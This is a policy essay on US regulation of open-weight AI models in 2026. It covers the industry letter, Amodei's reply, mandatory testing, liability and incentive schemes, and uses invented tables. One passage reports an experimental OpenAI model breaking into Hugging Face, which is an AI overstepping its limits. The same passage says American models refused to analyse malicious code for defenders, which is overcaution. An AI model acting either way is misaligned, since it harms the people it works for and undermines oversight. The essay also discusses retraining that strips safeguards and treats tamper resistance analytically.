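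The government soon became stricter about closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a framework backed by such threats is voluntary in name only.

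### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July made open weights a political problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Some officials were also reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

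Three days after Bessent's remarks, the industry replied with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counts 77 signatories, and Google and OpenAI were among them by the end of that weekend. The letter argues on economic grounds that open weights let more organisations use advanced AI, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can inspect. Hall gives a supporting example in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate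 because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July it published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most feared an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's, and such a government could keep its best model secret.

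Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Developers would test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He also disputed the letter's claim that openness helps defenders. He suggested that in biology an attacker might work quickly with widely available materials, while a defence took years. The letter could be right about software, which a company can patch in days, and Amodei about biology, because vaccinating a population takes longer.

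The letter and Amodei also differ on when evidence of danger should matter. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants the tests done before anyone gets the weights. Waiting for harm is riskier with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Signing the letter didn't commit a company to opposing mandatory tests. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules based on capability, with evaluations that models would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also had money at stake. Stricter rules for open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs open ones.

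### When a mandatory test becomes a ban

Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competition. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyber attacks credible, but it also thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

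Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban, as some critics claim, depends on what the regulator tests. In the following invented example, a model passes if its danger score is 50 or less.

| Open-weight model | Score as released | Score after harmful retraining | Result if the regulator tests the released version | Result if the regulator retrains it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 30 | Pass | Pass |
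| Strong model with ordinary refusals | 20 | 80 | Pass | Fail |
| Strong model with a durable safeguard | 20 | 45 | Pass | Pass |

If the regulator tests only the released version, ordinary refusals are enough to pass, and durable safeguards give the developer no advantage. If it retrains the model before testing, the rule bans strong open models until somebody builds a safeguard that withstands retraining. The critics would then be right about the near term, but tamper resistance would also decide releases, which it has never done under voluntary policies. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules as one promising method, and wrote that testing should settle whether such methods reduce the risk enough.

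A test could also act as a ban by delaying release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its evaluations, audits and purchasing conditions depend on methods that don't exist yet. If a law required approval before regulators had agreed on a method, developers might wait indefinitely, but if it allowed release by default until then, the requirement would have no effect.

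Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. His objection is weaker when an American model is well ahead of Chinese models, so testing such a model could be worthwhile even without China.

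### Open models outside the federal framework

The administration finished its framework in early August and excluded open models. It doesn't plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the document expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials excluded open models because a safety review means little if users can strip the safeguards afterwards, and because they want more American open models to compete with China's.

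The first explanation would be a reason to review durable safeguards, which users can't easily remove. But under the framework, developers get no credit for building them. The result resembles the two-tier system that *Beyond the Binary* warned European regulators against, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones face very little. However, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

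Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including adding their developers to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government hadn't used the list this way and was relying partly on procurement bans instead. A ban based on nationality gives Chinese developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because a safer model would still be banned.

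In 2025 the administration also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This would have given hosts a reason to demand safer models, even from developers beyond the reach of American courts. But because a host keeps the weights on its own servers and can add its own filters, it would mostly want protection against jailbreaks and hidden flaws, not against retraining by strangers.

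### Making developers pay for harm

Liability could make a developer count harm that it would otherwise ignore. The hypothetical developer described earlier gains 5 units from a release and could use a safeguard that removes 60% of the added harm.

| Share of the harm the developer counts | Releases without the safeguard if the added harm is below | Releases with the safeguard if the added harm is below |
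|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 25 |
| All | 5 | 12.5 |

If the developer has to pay for all the harm, the safeguard determines whether it releases models that add 5–12.5 units of harm, instead of 10–25. Durable safeguards would then matter for less dangerous models, and a model that added 20 units would stay private even with the safeguard. Stricter liability could therefore lead to more safeguards and fewer releases.

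A court would have to decide how far to hold the developer liable for what someone else did with a retrained copy of its model. The developer could use tests of how well its safeguards resist tampering to show that it had taken reasonable care, which is easier than proving the model was safe. Foreign developers with no American assets could ignore a judgment against them, so the cost would fall mainly on American companies.

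### Paying developers for safer open models

Other proposals would reward developers or widen access as the evidence improves.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to show | What happens if foreign developers don't take part |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | A pass in independent risk evaluations | American models compete with foreign ones that may have weaker safeguards |
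| Release in tiers | Evidence of safety that matches the level of access | People can download foreign models without the checks |
| Government purchasing | That the model meets performance and safety standards | Buyers get a safer choice, but attackers can choose another model |

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving leading American developers antitrust protection, which they want so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent evaluations.

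Antitrust protection for releasing models could affect companies whose business currently gives them no reason to publish. If the protection is worth more to a company than the sales it would lose, the company will want to release something, and a better safeguard could then lead to a release. But the company would earn the protection by releasing a model, whether or not the model is hard to tamper with, so it could choose an older or smaller one that passes without durable safeguards.

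The trade could even reward failure if a company kept its antitrust protection while its models failed the evaluation. A company that preferred to keep its models closed would then have little reason to help them pass. Congress could avoid this by ending the protection after a set period without a release, but that would pressure the evaluators to approve one.

*Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release. Under this approach, safety institutes could draw on safety cases, which are structured arguments that connect precise claims about a system to evidence. Most models might remain fully open. For a riskier but scientifically useful model, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as some medical databases admit only approved users. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox without getting the weights.

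Credentialed access still depends on every recipient keeping the weights secret. Meta tried a similar arrangement with the first Llama, and the weights leaked within a week. A sandbox avoids that problem but loses much of the appeal of open weights, because users can't keep the model or run it wherever they like.

Current tamper tests could supply part of the evidence for these schemes. For biology, a developer could report how much retraining a filtered model withstood under a published set of attacks. The developer couldn't yet show that a frontier-scale model was safe from attacks nobody had tried. Filtering also gives much less protection against misuse for hacking. An evaluator could therefore reject a weak safeguard with some confidence but would have more trouble approving a strong one.

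A buyer needs less from safety tests, because it can compare bids without deciding whether any model is safe in absolute terms. Under Hedlin's proposal for federal purchase commitments, the government could favour whichever capable model resisted a common set of attacks for longest. A contract might also persuade a company to publish its weights when it would otherwise lose $200 million in subscriptions by doing so. If the contract added $250 million in profit, publishing would leave the company $50 million better off, but it would get the contract only if its model had the safeguard. Developers would have an incentive to prepare for known attacks, so the government would need to keep some of its tests secret.

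### What has changed since September

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

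*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the AI companies agreed to in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could usefully ask Meta or Nvidia how an open model behaves after retraining, but the published commitments don't make release depend on the answer.

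The Commerce Department adopted a binding rule on 16 November, but it concerns chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes tighter limits on sales to third-party data centres abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP, whose chairman welcomed the rule, says it will block Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That could slow the rise of the open-weight baseline. But Chinese companies publish weights partly because they are short of chips, so the rule may give them more reason to do so.

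State laws require more disclosure than federal laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that would require independent testing for catastrophic risk every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. For open weights, testing before release matters most.

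Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards for models. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. That liability fits cases where an AI agent hacks someone on its own better than cases where a criminal has retrained the model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

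Any of the three could make tamper resistance count if the regulator tested open models after harmful retraining. The politics have become more favourable, since Democrats won both chambers in November and plan bills on independent testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But most of the SAFE AI Act, though not its emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, people will be able to download models that match today's best closed ones at hacking well before then.
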